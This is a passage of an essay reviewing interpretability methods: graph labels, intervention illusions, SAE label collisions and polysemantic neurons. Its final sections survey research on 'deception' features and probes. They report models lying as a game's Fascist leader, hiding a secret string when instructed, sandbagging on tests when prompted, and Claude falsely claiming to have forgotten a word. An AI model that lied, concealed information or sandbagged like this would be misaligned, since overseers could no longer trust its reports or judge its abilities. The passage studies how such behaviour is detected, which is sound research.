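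The influence of one feature on another in a graph had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the effect of removing the first feature from the real model, so the graphs do contain information about cause and effect. But Ameisen and colleagues call their checks of individual explanations very coarse. They usually change a whole supernode at once, look at the direction of the effect, and use the layers where the effect is largest. Such a test can support a supernode's overall role, but it doesn't show that the label fits every feature in it.

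Researchers who studied features in Claude 3.5 Haiku say their labels are typically much too coarse to describe exactly when features are active. For example, they wrote twelve prompts that the model completes with "during". If the model had a general "say *during*" feature, it should have been active on all twelve prompts, but no feature was active on all of them. Each feature with that label probably promotes "during" only in certain contexts.

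An explanation can be misleading even if every label in it is right. When Haiku answered a multiple-choice question about the year the Second World War ended, the graph traced its answer "B" to a feature that is active after "(b)". The graph didn't show how the model identified 1945 as correct. The model seems to use attention for that step, and these graphs treat attention patterns as fixed. A reader could conclude that the model had just copied a letter.

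Researchers are now automating graph labelling. *ADAG* (2026) groups neurons after measuring their influences within the graph, then writes a description of each group. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) gives feature descriptions to a language model, which sorts them into named supernodes. Its abstract reports that, on questions that require an intermediate step, the method found a supernode for that step in 97 of 100 prompts.

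This is a good result, but the method works from feature descriptions, so mistakes in them can carry over into the group names. The method also ignores where each feature is active in the prompt and how features influence one another. On arithmetic questions, its labels were too coarse to show the known structure.

In one graph, supernodes about rivers were active although the prompt didn't mention water. When the researchers let the model continue, it wrote "Fork of the Flathead River", and they suggest that the model had been planning ahead. The continuation is consistent with planning, but a more direct test would be to lower the river features' activations and see whether the river disappears from the text. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) proposes another way to reduce the work of naming supernodes, and its abstract notes that automatic labels often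 lack a causal test.

### When an intervention misleads

Causal tests can produce false impressions of their own, according to Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*. They studied interventions that copy only one direction of a model's activations from one run into another. They illustrate the problem with a tiny network that outputs whatever number $x$ it receives. It first computes three hidden numbers and then combines them:

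$$(h_1, h_2, h_3) = (x, 0, x), \qquad \text{output} = 0\,h_1 + 2\,h_2 + 1\,h_3 = x.$$

The third number passes $x$ to the output. The first also contains $x$, but the output doesn't depend on it. The second could affect the output, but it is always 0.

Suppose someone runs the network on 1 and copies in the values from a run on 5, but only along a direction that combines $h_1$ and $h_2$ equally. The hidden numbers change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The output changes because the intervention moves part of the difference in $h_1$, which normally has no effect, into $h_2$, which is normally zero. The label "the input" would therefore describe a path that the intervention created, even though the result appears to support it.

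Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in the circuit GPT-2 Small uses to identify indirect objects. They searched two places for a direction that represents which of the two names in the prompt comes first. One was the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to contribute little to this task. The other was the residual stream, the running total of layer outputs that later layers take as input. They intervened on each direction, then repeated the intervention without the direction's inert part, which the following weights cancel out.

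The table shows how much each intervention reduced the model's preference for the right name. A value above 100 percent means the model preferred the wrong name on average.

| What the researchers copied | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| All neurons in layer 8 | −8% | 0% |
| The direction found among those neurons | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
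| The direction found in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its inert part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

Removing the inert part eliminated most of the effect in the neurons, as expected if the intervention had opened a normally silent path, but left most of the effect in the residual stream. Makelov and colleagues conclude that the residual stream direction is real and the neuron direction is an illusion.

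Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion". They argue that a network's activations naturally vary in directions that have no effect through later weights, so even a correct direction will usually have a part that does nothing. Some of them had developed the search method that Makelov et al. criticised.

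They try to show this with $h_3$ in the tiny network, which both sides agree carries the signal. Removing the inert part of its direction leaves $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, copying along the remaining direction raises the output from 1 to only 1.8, so the test would wrongly classify $h_3$ as an illusion.

However, this result depends on leaving the new direction at its reduced length. If we scale it to length 1, as is normal when copying along a direction, the hidden numbers become $(1, 1.6, 1.8)$ and the output is $2 \times 1.6 + 1.8 = 5$, the full effect. Wu and colleagues say in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but in this example it removes the loss. The supposedly illusory direction also passes the rescaled test, because removing its inert part leaves the same direction. The network is therefore too simple to show whether the test works.

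Their objection to the measurements is stronger. Intervening on the direction in the neurons removed 46.7 percent of the model's preference but changed only 4.2 percent of its answers. If a model gives the right name a probability of 50.5 percent and an intervention lowers this to 50.25 percent, about half of the preference is gone by this measure, although the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues had defended the measure by arguing that several parts of a circuit often contribute to one answer, so three effects of this size together could change it.

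The two teams disagree less about this circuit than the titles of their papers suggest. Wu and colleagues also found the position of the names in the residual stream at layer 8, where their direction changed about 70 percent of the answers. They found almost no sign of it in the neurons. Neither team would label the direction in the neurons "name position". Makelov and colleagues think the intervention created its apparent role, while Wu and colleagues regard a 4 percent success rate as a failure to find anything.

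## Structure that labels hide

Labelling the direction in GPT-2's neurons "name position" would mean seeing structure that isn't there. People make the opposite error when they miss structure worth finding in a network because its label, or a judgment that no label fits, gives them no reason to look.

### One label for 101 features

A label can be accurate for one feature and fit dozens of others equally well. McCann (2026) calls this *descriptive collision* in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*. McCann examined the labels released with *Sparse Feature Circuits*, which an expert wrote by hand after seeing each feature's full activations. The 722 labeled features come from two language models, Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 70M, and have only 235 different labels. About 82 percent of the features share their label with at least one other.

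The most common label, "plural nouns", hides differences among the 101 features that share it. McCann reports in the abstract that they span 18 layers and four types of component, though there may be fewer than 18 layers, because a table in the paper counts each combination of layer and component separately. Even so, the features come from different stages of the computation, with some in the token embeddings and others in the outputs of attention or of the neurons. According to the expert's notes, some are active in algebra, some in scientific texts and some in several languages, while others predict words such as "are".

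McCann defines a feature's collision cluster as all the features with exactly the same label. To measure how much a label narrows things down, suppose that someone picks one of $N$ features at random and tells you only its label. If $n_a$ features have the label $a$, your remaining uncertainty is, on average,

$$H = \sum_a \frac{n_a}{N} \log_2 n_a$$

bits. This is zero if every feature has its own label. For these 722 features it is 2.85 bits, compared with 9.5 bits before you heard the label. That is like having to choose among $2^{2.85} \approx 7$ equally likely features.

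The average label covers only about three features, but that average understates the problem because large clusters contain many of the features. Based on the cluster sizes McCann reports, a feature picked at random is in a cluster of more than 20 features on average.

These figures shouldn't be applied to whole dictionaries. The 15 most common labels all concern singular and plural words or the pronouns "he" and "she", so the collection concentrates on a small area of grammar where labels are bound to repeat. But counting only exact matches misses some collisions, because "promotes plural verbs" and "predicts plural verbs" count as different labels.

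McCann expects automatically written labels to collide even more, but hasn't tested this. Exact repeats may well be rarer, because explainer models often write descriptions longer than the three words typical here. But features with differently worded labels can still behave alike, as the five coffee features in layer 18 of Llama 3.1 showed.

### Why a high score doesn't help

McCann also proves that two features get the same detection score if they have the same label and are active on exactly the same test passages, because the test uses only the label and the activity. So a score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" on one feature doesn't show that the label fits this feature any better than it fits the other 100.

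Collision overlaps with the problem of labels that are too broad, though McCann presents the two as separate. If one "plural nouns" feature is active only in algebra and another only in chemistry, each label has low precision, and a test with enough plural nouns from other subjects would reveal it. In the remaining cases, the features are active on the same text but at different places in the network. Describing when they are active could not distinguish them, so readers would also need to know each feature's location and effect.

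McCann proposes a *discrimination score* for features that differ in activity. It compares a feature with those whose activity is most similar, for example the closest eight. For each of these neighbours, a judge model sees four pairs of passages. One passage in each pair activates only the original feature, and the other activates only the neighbour. The judge uses the original feature's label to guess which passage activates that feature. If the label fits both features equally well, the judge will be right about half the time. McCann hasn't run this test, which would take about 32 times as much compute as a detection score.

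A simpler proposal is to divide a label's detection score by the size of its cluster. A score of 0.95 for "plural nouns" would fall to about 0.009. This seems too crude, because anyone could restore the score by changing the label to "nouns in the plural". It would also penalize accurate labels when a model really does represent the same concept in several layers, which McCann acknowledges is possible.

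Label collisions, where different features have the same label, matter most when someone draws a conclusion about the model. Suppose a researcher switches off one of 101 features labeled "plural nouns" and the model still writes "the dogs are" instead of "the dogs is". A reader might conclude that the model doesn't use information about plural nouns to choose the verb, but any of the other 100 features could be supplying that information.

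### When "polysemantic" is the label

One neuron can also need several descriptions. *NeuronScope* (2026) argues that methods that give each neuron a single description produce vague generalisations that miss its specific patterns. Its AI agents break a broad first explanation into parts, group the parts by meaning, and revise each description against the neuron's activations. Using several descriptions makes sense if the neuron really is polysemantic, meaning that it responds to unrelated things. But people may have called it polysemantic only because they failed to see what its examples have in common.

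The label "polysemantic" discourages further work because it suggests that no short description exists. It is also easy to confuse with its usual explanation, *superposition*, in which a network represents more concepts than it has neurons. *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* points out that a neuron could respond to several things for other reasons. For example, a network might have no more concepts than neurons but represent them along directions that don't line up with individual neurons.

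In October 2026, Cammarata argued that the field had misread its best-known examples. The most famous is a neuron in InceptionV1, an early image classifier, that responds to cat faces and the fronts of cars. According to Newsroom America's *Goodfire researcher's 26,000-word post claims AI models may be easier to understand* (2026), Cammarata now thinks this neuron responds to a V shape that both share.

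Another example is a circuit that Cammarata and Chris Olah found in 2019. A car feature seemed to spread into a set of unrelated dog neurons, and they concluded that the network was hiding the car there for later neurons to recover. Cammarata now says that no later neuron uses that combination, so nothing was hidden. This argument is better than the one about the V shape because it relies on network connections that other people can check rather than on whether a description sounds right.

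Researchers had found almost no interpretable neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1. Cammarata attributes this to flaws in the network's design and to weak tools. When he adopted later design improvements but kept the network's size and training data the same, he found that 99 to 100 percent of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret. This suggests that the difficulty wasn't an inevitable result of having too few neurons. The original neurons may still have been as messy as they looked, so the result doesn't show that earlier researchers misread them.

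Cammarata thinks most of the remaining cases come from *recursive generalization*, in which a neuron gradually extends its role to related things. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the final examples would find the combination arbitrary. A chain of small steps can connect almost anything, so a neuron with an understandable history may still have no short label that lets a reader predict what activates it.

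Tools can also make related roles look unrelated. One neuron responds to text about the Titanic and seemed to have other, unrelated roles. In many of the seemingly unrelated cases, the next word was "boat". The tool didn't reveal this connection because it used only the text before each activation.

### The "John" neuron

Shone and Dunlap's "John" neuron, number 2760 in layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B, looks polysemantic from its inputs, but its output looks simple. It contributes to answers about a password-cracking tool and about the author of the fourth Gospel, and in both cases it promotes the name "John", which its automated description leaves out.

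The reason that output can be simpler lies in how a neuron works. If its activation is $a$, it adds

$$a\,\mathbf{w}$$

to the running total that later layers read, where $\mathbf{w}$ is a list of numbers fixed in training. However varied the texts that activate the neuron, it always pushes along the same line. Only the amount and the sign can change. In the "John" neuron, only negative activations have an effect, so it always pushes in the direction $-\mathbf{w}$.

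Shone and Dunlap used a tool called the J-lens to interpret what neurons add. They tested their interpretations by switching neurons off and moving their outputs to other layers. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1 percent or less of the cases they sampled. A neuron's output kept roughly the same meaning in most layers. They usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong, but these neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact.

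In a companion study, Shone and Dunlap report that neurons chosen partly by these readings steer a model about as well as trained methods do. This supports the readings, because an interpretation that merely sounded plausible probably wouldn't help anyone change the model's behaviour.

Some of the other 99 percent of neurons may also respond to more than one thing. The "John" neuron is active for both password tools and the Gospels, which are unrelated. The words "at once" also allow for a neuron that adds one concept when its activation is positive and another when it is negative. Goodfire's researchers answer other questions, as the table shows.

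| Source | What they counted | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Cammarata | Neurons in Qwen3-32B, with positive and negative activations counted separately | About 90% have one main job, 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood |
| Tigges and colleagues | Neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, grouped by how they interact with other neurons | Most have one role, or one that has far more effect than the others |
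| Shone and Dunlap | Sampled cases of what a neuron adds to the model's running total | In about 1% or fewer, it adds two unrelated concepts at once |

The label "John" reveals structure that the automated description had hidden, but it could also lead readers to conclude wrongly that the model connects the apostle with the software. The two Johns share only a name, so the neuron might be better described as promoting a word than as representing one concept, much as the "coff" feature responds to letters.

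### What the critics say

Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, and its reception was mixed. Chris Potts of Stanford University, who helped test OpenAI's neuron labels in 2023, considers it little more than a hunch and doesn't think it makes the underlying problems any easier, according to Newsroom America's summary of an MIT Technology Review article. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind also disputes the claim, according to IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean' Says the Researcher* (2026).

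Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center objects that researchers understand less than 0.01 percent of the inner workings of leading models, and that the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90 percent could both be roughly right. Knowing each neuron's main function is like having a good dictionary for a language. You still wouldn't know what a particular book says, especially one with billions of words.

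Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that neurons are as sparse a basis as SAE features, so switching to SAEs doesn't necessarily leave fewer units to explain. But even a few percent of a model's neurons can be a large number. inneratom-ai (2026), in *LLMs are not already clean, part 1*, measured how many neurons 23 open models must keep on each token to limit the rise in prediction error to 2.9 percent, the increase in Goodfire's experiment. In Google's Gemma 3 family, the share fell from 37.9 percent in the smallest model to 21.5 percent in the largest, but the number rose from about 14,000 to about 286,000 because the largest model has so many more neurons.

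Even if every neuron had a perfect label, nobody could read 286,000 labels to understand one token. The result is compatible with the claim that most neurons have one main job, because it concerns how many neurons the model needs, not what they mean. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90 percent figure.

The same post gives one reason neurons could look cleaner than they are. The model that Tigges and colleagues studied is a mixture of experts, which sends each token to only a few of its many small subnetworks. A subnetwork's neurons can look highly selective because they receive only certain tokens. In two other models of this kind, inneratom-ai grouped the same tokens with a standard statistical method instead of using the models' own routing. The neurons looked almost as selective, so much of the apparent order in those models came from the sorting. The post warns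 that this may not apply to the model Goodfire tested, where routing depends less on the token's identity.

*Neurons Speak in Ranges*, however, reports that even the neurons most strongly associated with a concept consistently respond to other concepts too. Each concept tends to have its own range of activation, with little overlap between the ranges. If so, someone who labels a neuron from its strongest activations could miss a second concept that activates it moderately. In Cammarata's examples, the weaker activations seem more closely related to the neuron's main concept. A neuron for Donald Trump activates weakly on MAGA hats and people connected with him, and the Titanic neuron does so on other voyages and steam engines. Only a random sample of neurons can show how often weaker activations are related in this way.

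### Telling a discovery from a good story

The biggest worry about reinterpreting polysemantic neurons is that people can find a unifying story for almost anything. Cat faces and car fronts may share a V shape, but both also have two shiny round parts side by side. Bolukbasi and colleagues' annotators saw a pattern in about a third of their judgements of random sentences, although they weren't trying to defend a theory.

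The risk grows with the number of stories that someone tries. Suppose that a person or an AI agent considers 50 possible descriptions, and that each has a 5 percent chance of fitting the examples by luck. If these chances are independent, the probability that at least one description fits is

$$1 - 0.95^{50} \approx 0.92.$$

Testing each description on new examples, chosen after the description is fixed, would rule out most descriptions that fit the first set by luck. If the new set is as hard to fit as the first, a lucky description has only a 5 percent chance of fitting again.

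For the cat and car neuron, the new examples should include pictures for which the possible explanations predict different responses. If the V shape is responsible, the neuron should respond to a V on its own, such as an open pair of scissors, and respond less to a cat's face when something covers the V. If the eyes and headlights are responsible, covering those should reduce the response more than covering the V does.

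It would also help to know how often the same method finds a unifying story where none exists. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* recommends testing a finding against explicit alternatives. Here, the alternative is that a neuron has two unrelated jobs. Researchers could create decoys by mixing the top passages of two unrelated neurons and presenting them as the examples of one. If the AI agents or people who judge real neurons find one main job in a share $d$ of the decoys, and in a share $r$ of the real neurons, then the share of real neurons that have one job is about

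$$t = \frac{r - d}{1 - d}.$$

This assumes that the judges always recognize a neuron that really has a single job, and that they mistake decoys for single-job neurons about as often as they do real neurons with two jobs. With $r = 0.9$, the estimate would be almost 90 percent if the decoy rate were 5 percent, and 50 percent if it were 80 percent.

Another check is to have several people explain the same neuron independently. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* mentions a neuroscience study in which research groups given the same data and question reached different results. If one person says "V shape", another says "headlights and eyes", and a third says "symmetry", and all three descriptions fit, then fitting is weak evidence that any one of them is correct.

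Recursive generalization predicts that a neuron acquires its responses in a certain order during training, each new one close to something it already responds to. For example, it should respond to "diy" before "do it yourself". Researchers could test this without relying on anyone's ability to invent a story that connects the responses. They could write down the expected order from the finished network, then check saved copies from earlier in training. If unrelated responses often appeared at the same time, that would count against the theory.

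Tigges and colleagues rely less on whether texts look alike and more on a neuron's connections. They trace which earlier neurons drive it and which later ones use its output, then group its activations by these connections. They also say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic, and that whether a neuron counts as polysemantic can depend on what counts as a single concept. Grouping by connections still leaves that choice to researchers, who must decide how similar two sets of connections have to be to belong together, but others can repeat the analysis with different cut-offs.

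### Recognising a feature without naming it

Arguments about whether "V shape" or "John" is one concept are partly arguments about words. Tian and colleagues measured a feature's sensitivity from examples alone, without describing the feature in words. Paulo and Belrose (2026) assess interpretability the same way in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. They count a feature as interpretable if a person can tell the passages that activate it from those that don't, even if nobody can describe the difference.

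Their main test adapts one for topic models, in which people look for the word that doesn't belong in a list. A person or a language model sees five passages of 32 tokens and tries to find the intruder, the one that doesn't activate the feature. The other four have their active tokens highlighted, while the intruder has random tokens highlighted. Guessing would succeed 20 percent of the time.

Paulo and Belrose tried this task themselves on 105 SAE features from SmolLM2, a small language model. They found the intruder 64 percent of the time on average, and 78 percent when the other passages were among those that activated the feature most strongly. They scored above 80 percent on a third of the features and below 30 percent on one in seven. They had published earlier work on feature labels, so they had far more practice than most people. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores on the same features were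 usually lower but followed theirs closely (a rank correlation of 0.83).

They also developed a faster version that needs only a small model, which turns each passage into a list of numbers. For a new passage $q$, it calculates

$$\Delta = \text{average similarity of } q \text{ to active passages} - \text{average similarity of } q \text{ to inactive ones}.$$

If a feature is interpretable by this standard, $\Delta$ should be higher for passages that activate it. The resulting scores correlated at 0.78 with the human ones when the researchers had trained the small model on similar tasks, and at 0.42 without that training.

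If labels often fail on features that people can recognise, scores based on labels should disagree with the human scores. The evidence for this is mixed. Detection scores had a correlation of only 0.48 with human accuracy at finding intruders, but fuzzing scores, which also depend on labels, reached 0.77. The low figure for detection therefore probably has more to do with the test than with any inability to put features into words. Fuzzing and the intruder task both highlight particular tokens, whereas detection uses whole passages.

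Finding the intruder also doesn't prove that a feature has no name. Someone who sees "2 grams", "10 tons", "60 milligrams" and "40 minutes" next to a passage about a dog probably thinks "units of measurement" before answering. Many intruders will differ in obvious ways because they come from passages that activate other features, so a person could easily spot a passage about dogs among four about coffee without learning that the feature is also active on coffins.

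In a variation of the method, all five passages activated the feature, but the intruder did so at a different level from the other four. When the intruder was among the weakest activations and the others were among the strongest, Llama 3.1 70B found it 51 percent of the time. If most features simply switched on for one concept, strong and weak examples would look alike and the model would have done no better than guessing. A single label, such as "units of measurement", usually leaves out what changes as the activation gets stronger.

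When the four passages were weak and the intruder was strong, however, the model was right only about 13 percent of the time, which is worse than guessing. This may be because weak examples vary so much that one of them often looks more out of place than the strong one. If so, the strongest examples make the feature look more uniform than it is.

Tests without labels are especially useful for images, where a texture or a curve may be easy to recognise but hard to describe. *Choosing the right basis for interpretability* (Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues, 2026) uses psychophysical experiments, which measure how people respond to controlled stimuli, to compare neurons with directions found by SAEs and similar methods. People judge the units from visual examples, so their answers don't depend on whether a researcher has found the right phrase. The same approach would suit the dispute over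 polysemantic neurons. If people who have seen the cats and cars that activate a neuron can predict which other pictures activate it, they have grasped some regularity, whether or not they would call it a V.

To find features that people can recognise but not name, researchers could add a second step. Everyone who does well on the intruder task for a feature would write a description of it. Other people would then attempt the same task using that description instead of the active examples. If the first group scored 90 percent and the second did little better than guessing, the examples would contain something that the descriptions left out. Researchers would need several writers per feature, since one poor description doesn't show that a good one is impossible.

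## Labels such as “deception” in safety research

The label "deception" can mislead people because they already know the word. A feature with this label may be active on text about deception, such as a detective novel with a lying butler, when the model isn't deceiving anyone. Safety researchers mostly want to detect the model's own deception, but most labels are based on ordinary web text, in which people describe lies but no language model is lying.

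### Secrecy, honesty and internal conflict

Templeton and colleagues hoped in 2024 that features would eventually help detect lying. Some of their labels sound more alarming than the examples behind them. In AI safety, a "treacherous turn" is when an AI system that has behaved well turns against people once it is strong enough. The top examples for the feature "treacherous turns" include a company that adds advertisements once its platform is dominant, and a prosecutor who breaks a promise. The label is fair because both are betrayals, but neither example involves AI.

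Steering gave some of the labels more support. When Templeton and colleagues raised a secrecy feature to five times its highest recorded activation, Claude 3 Sonnet's reasoning before its answer included a plan to lie to the user and keep a secret. The feature can therefore produce secretive behaviour when pushed far beyond its usual range, but it may not do so in ordinary use. The researchers give the same warning about their features for hateful text.

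They also tried to correct an untruthful answer. They asked Claude to forget a word, which a language model can't do on request, and Claude claimed it had. A feature they label "internal conflicts and dilemmas" was active just before this answer. When they raised this feature to twice its highest activation, Claude gave the word and explained that it couldn't really forget. Raising a feature for openness and honesty also produced an accurate answer.

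Being asked to do something impossible is itself a dilemma, so the feature may have represented Claude's situation, as it does for characters in novels. Claude may also have taken the request as an invitation to pretend. The label therefore does not establish that Claude knew it was lying and was torn about it. The label was still useful, because the team might not have thought of looking for internal conflict, and the identifier 1M/284095 would have given them no reason to try steering that feature.

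In another test, Templeton and colleagues asked Claude questions about itself, such as "How do you feel?" The most active features included ones for ghosts and souls, for cheerful but insincere replies, and for AI that becomes self-aware and threatens humanity. They warn that these results don't show that Claude is conscious or has malicious goals. A model might use features about emotions, for example, to produce a reply saying that it has no emotions.

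### Lying in a game

In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) looked at features while models were lying. They adapted a party game in which most players are Liberals, a few are secretly Fascists, and the Fascists win if their leader becomes president. A language model reads an invented transcript of the first five rounds and takes over as the Fascist leader in the sixth. Two players demand to know which side it is on. The rules forbid lying in speeches, but nobody enforces them.

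All 38 models lied in at least one trial. Some models had only two trials, and Grok 3 lied in just 2 of 10. The prompt told the models to play "ruthlessly to win", and the researchers acknowledge that the game can't show whether models would lie without such encouragement.

In a public SAE for Google's Gemma 2, DeLeeuw and colleagues checked features whose automatic labels suggested dishonesty. Four were inactive in most of the lies: "deception and betrayal", "falsehoods in political speech", "deception and manipulation" and "misinformation in news contexts". Only a feature labelled "secrecy in interactions" was reliably active. They don't report how often each feature was active, so "most" could mean just over half or nearly all.

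They then tried to stop Llama 3.3 70B from lying by steering more than 100 hand-picked features. In this version of the game, the teams were snails and slugs. The model was the slug leader, and it kept saying it was a snail whether they set the feature labeled "tactical deception and misdirection methods" to its minimum or its maximum. By contrast, steering a feature for bananas stopped the model from mentioning bananas.

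There were a few exceptions. Turning three features down together sometimes prevented the lie but made the text much less coherent. Turning up "articles and linking words in formal declarations" led to guilty confessions that sounded like public apologies. Only one feature, "people falling for deception or trickery", could make the model lie when it otherwise wouldn't. Its label describes the victims, so someone who wanted to make a model lie would probably have tried "tactical deception" first.

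### Why the features might have been inactive

Several explanations are possible, and they predict different results in further tests.

| Explanation | Prediction |
|---|---|
| The labels are wrong | The features are often inactive even on stories about deception |
| The features respond to text about deception | They are active on such stories, and on honest summaries of them, but not on lies that don't mention lying |
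| The SAE lost the relevant information | A classifier can recognise lies from the model's full activations but not from the SAE's features |
| There were too few cases | The features are active in many lies when researchers test more of them |
| The model was only playing a part | The features are inactive in games but active when a model deceives someone outside one |

The most plausible explanation is that the features respond to text about deception. In one lie, Gemma claimed to be a Liberal who believed in transparency and open government. We wouldn't expect a feature that responds to descriptions of betrayal to activate on this speech, because a successful lie reads like an honest statement.

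Features for reasoning have a similar problem. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* reports that 45 to 90 percent of candidate features became active when the researchers inserted a few associated tokens into text without reasoning. Researchers could test "deception" features the same way, by inserting words such as "betrayal" into honest text.

*Beyond Liars' Bench* (2026) provides some evidence against the idea that SAEs lose the relevant information. It compared classifiers trained on Gemma 2 27B's full activations with classifiers trained on SAE features from the same layer. The SAE versions detected deception about as well or slightly worse on most datasets. Gemma 2 27B is larger than the model DeLeeuw and colleagues examined, so their SAE could still have been unsuitable.

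The information may also be in features that nobody would find by searching for "deception". A forum post, *43 SAE features differentiate concealment from confession*, studied a model that Anthropic had trained to be deceptive. It compared responses in which the model hid something with those in which the model confessed, and found 43 features whose activity differed even after a strict correction for the number of tests. Some reflected language patterns the model had before its deceptive training.

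DeLeeuw and colleagues also compared behaviour directly, using 149 prompts that tempted a model to trade on inside information. Average feature activations differed clearly between responses that made the trade and those that refused. The researchers think this reflects ethical decision-making, but the features that differed most had labels such as "quantity fields in structured data" and "trade execution code patterns". A response that places an order naturally contains quantities and trading instructions, so these features could separate the two groups without representing anything about ethics.

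Small samples could explain part of the result too. If a feature is active in a quarter of all lies, the probability that it is inactive in ten independent ones is

$$0.75^{10} \approx 0.06.$$

That is unlikely for one feature but less surprising when researchers check several. It would be a poor explanation for features that are supposed to be active in nearly every lie.

Finally, the models may not have been deceiving anyone in the relevant sense. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) argues that a model in a fictional scenario may be trying to create a false belief or following an instruction to play a deceptive character. If it is playing a character, there may be no deceptive intent to detect. This is a serious possibility here because the other players' speeches were all written in advance and the prompt told the model to win.

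### Steering features labelled "secret"

*Transcoders for Investigating Deception in Language Models* (Lim, Leow and Chia, July 2026) used a different method and seemed to reach the opposite conclusion. It studied Qwen3-4B, a small open model, with transcoders, which are networks that learn features by approximating a layer's computation instead of reconstructing its activations.

The researchers wrote 100 prompts in which they gave the model a random string of characters, said the string had to stay hidden, and then asked for it. They counted a response as deceptive if the model didn't reveal the string. To find relevant features, they started from words such as "hidden" and "confidential" in the prompts and traced connections to the output, noting features linked to secrecy, concealment or negation. They kept only the 112 features that, when steered, changed a deceptive response into a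 non-deceptive one or the reverse.

If a feature's original activation is $a$, they steered it to

$$a + 5a = 6a \qquad \text{or} \qquad a - 5a = -4a.$$

The researchers first steered the ten features that appeared in the most prompts. They then steered the two with the most connections to the others, "obscuring information" and "secrets/confidentiality". For comparison, they steered each of the 28 possible pairs of the remaining eight.

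| Features steered | Hidden strings revealed after lowering | Revealed strings hidden after raising |
|---|---|---|
| Ten most common | 100% | 21% |
| The two most connected | 100% | 17.3% |
| Other pairs, on average | 45.8% | 3.7% |

Lim and colleagues report $p < 0.001$ for these effects. They compared the ten most common features with 100 groups of ten others from their list. By the usual formula, ranking above all 100 groups gives a p-value of about 0.01, and ranking above all 28 pairs gives about 0.03. The reported values are therefore too small to come from a simple ranking, though the results would still be statistically significant at the usual 0.05 threshold.

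The bigger problem is that the control groups can't show whether features with these labels work better than features labelled "coffee". Every feature on the list was there because steering it had already changed an answer, and nearly all had labels about similar subjects. Comparing them with each other may show which ones have the strongest effect, but only within that group. Steering by multiplying a feature's activation also does nothing when the activation is zero, so the most common features could have had the strongest effects mainly because they were active on more of the prompts.

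The list also includes the "secrets/confidentiality" feature three times, once as "secret", and two other features twice. Unless the researchers removed these repeats, some of the control groups of ten may have included features they were meant to exclude.

Raising the ten features also caused half of the responses that had kept the string hidden to reveal it. This would be surprising if more activity in these features meant more deception. Very strong steering in either direction may have disrupted the model's ability to follow the instruction.

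The forum post *Can SAE steering reveal sandbagging?* describes an experiment on *sandbagging*, or deliberately doing badly on a test. It included the comparison with unrelated features that Lim and colleagues lacked. The researchers prompted Llama 3.3 70B to hide its abilities, then steered it, which recovered up to about 25 percent of its true performance. Features labeled as related to deception, sandbagging or being tested did slightly better than unrelated ones, though the results were mixed. If the control features had also been about deception, the researchers couldn't have seen how small the advantage was.

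### Whether the two results conflict

Lim and colleagues changed their model's behaviour with features they describe as deception-related, but DeLeeuw and colleagues mostly could not. Only two of the 112 entries on Lim's list contain the word "deception", and the most common label is "secret".

The behaviours also differed. Lim and colleagues define deception as withholding information because of an explicit instruction. By that definition, a bank clerk who refuses to reveal a customer's PIN is deceiving the person who asks. In the game, by contrast, the model had to make a false statement about itself.

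The prompts in the transcoder study also told the model that the string had to stay hidden, so features for "hidden" and "secret" could be active because of the text alone. Turning them down may have weakened the effect of that instruction. This would explain why the model revealed the string, even if it has no mechanism for deception.

The two results are therefore fairly consistent. The one feature reliably active in the game was "secrecy in interactions", and the model had a secret to keep there too. Features about secrecy may help a model keep secrets, but neither study shows that a feature labelled "deception" is active whenever a model lies. If we apply McDermott's renaming test and change "deception feature" to "feature 95840, active on text about secrets", the transcoder study is still evidence about keeping secrets, but it no longer sounds like evidence about lying.

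A direct test would steer the same features in the same model on two kinds of prompt. One would let the model keep a secret by openly declining to answer, and the other would let it do so only by saying something false. If steering affected secret-keeping equally in both, "secrecy" would be a better label than "deception". *Position*, the paper on making the study of AI more scientific, points out that the best direction for predicting a behaviour can differ from the best one for changing it. This is a reason not to rely on steering alone, since a feature that fails to prevent lies could still help to detect them.

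### Sarcasm, recitals and translations

*Position* also tested whether two deception probes react to harmless text. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had trained both on the activations of Llama 3.3 70B, one using honest and deceptive completions of factual statements and the other using role-play in which characters had a reason to lie. The probes are classifiers, not SAE features, but the name "deception probe" encourages the same inference as the label "deception".

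The researchers wrote tests in which the model produced falsehoods, or repeated someone else's, without trying to fool anyone, so the correct verdict was always "honest". In one, it gave silly answers in a game of "wrong answers only". In another, it played an actor reciting a student's false excuse about a grandmother's surgery.

| Type of test | Share wrongly classified as deceptive |
|---|---|
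| Sarcasm, wrong answers only, counterfactuals, reciting a line | 87–100% with both probes |
| Playing a medieval peasant | 96% with the role-play probe, 4% with the other |
| Playing an alien, paraphrasing a lie, translating a lie | Below 36% with both probes |

These results show that the probes often respond to something other than an intention to deceive, so a flag can be weak evidence of a lie. Suppose that half of a set of responses are lies and the rest are harmless recitals. If a probe flagged every lie but also 87 percent of the recitals, a flag would raise the probability that a response is a lie from 50 percent to only about 53 percent.

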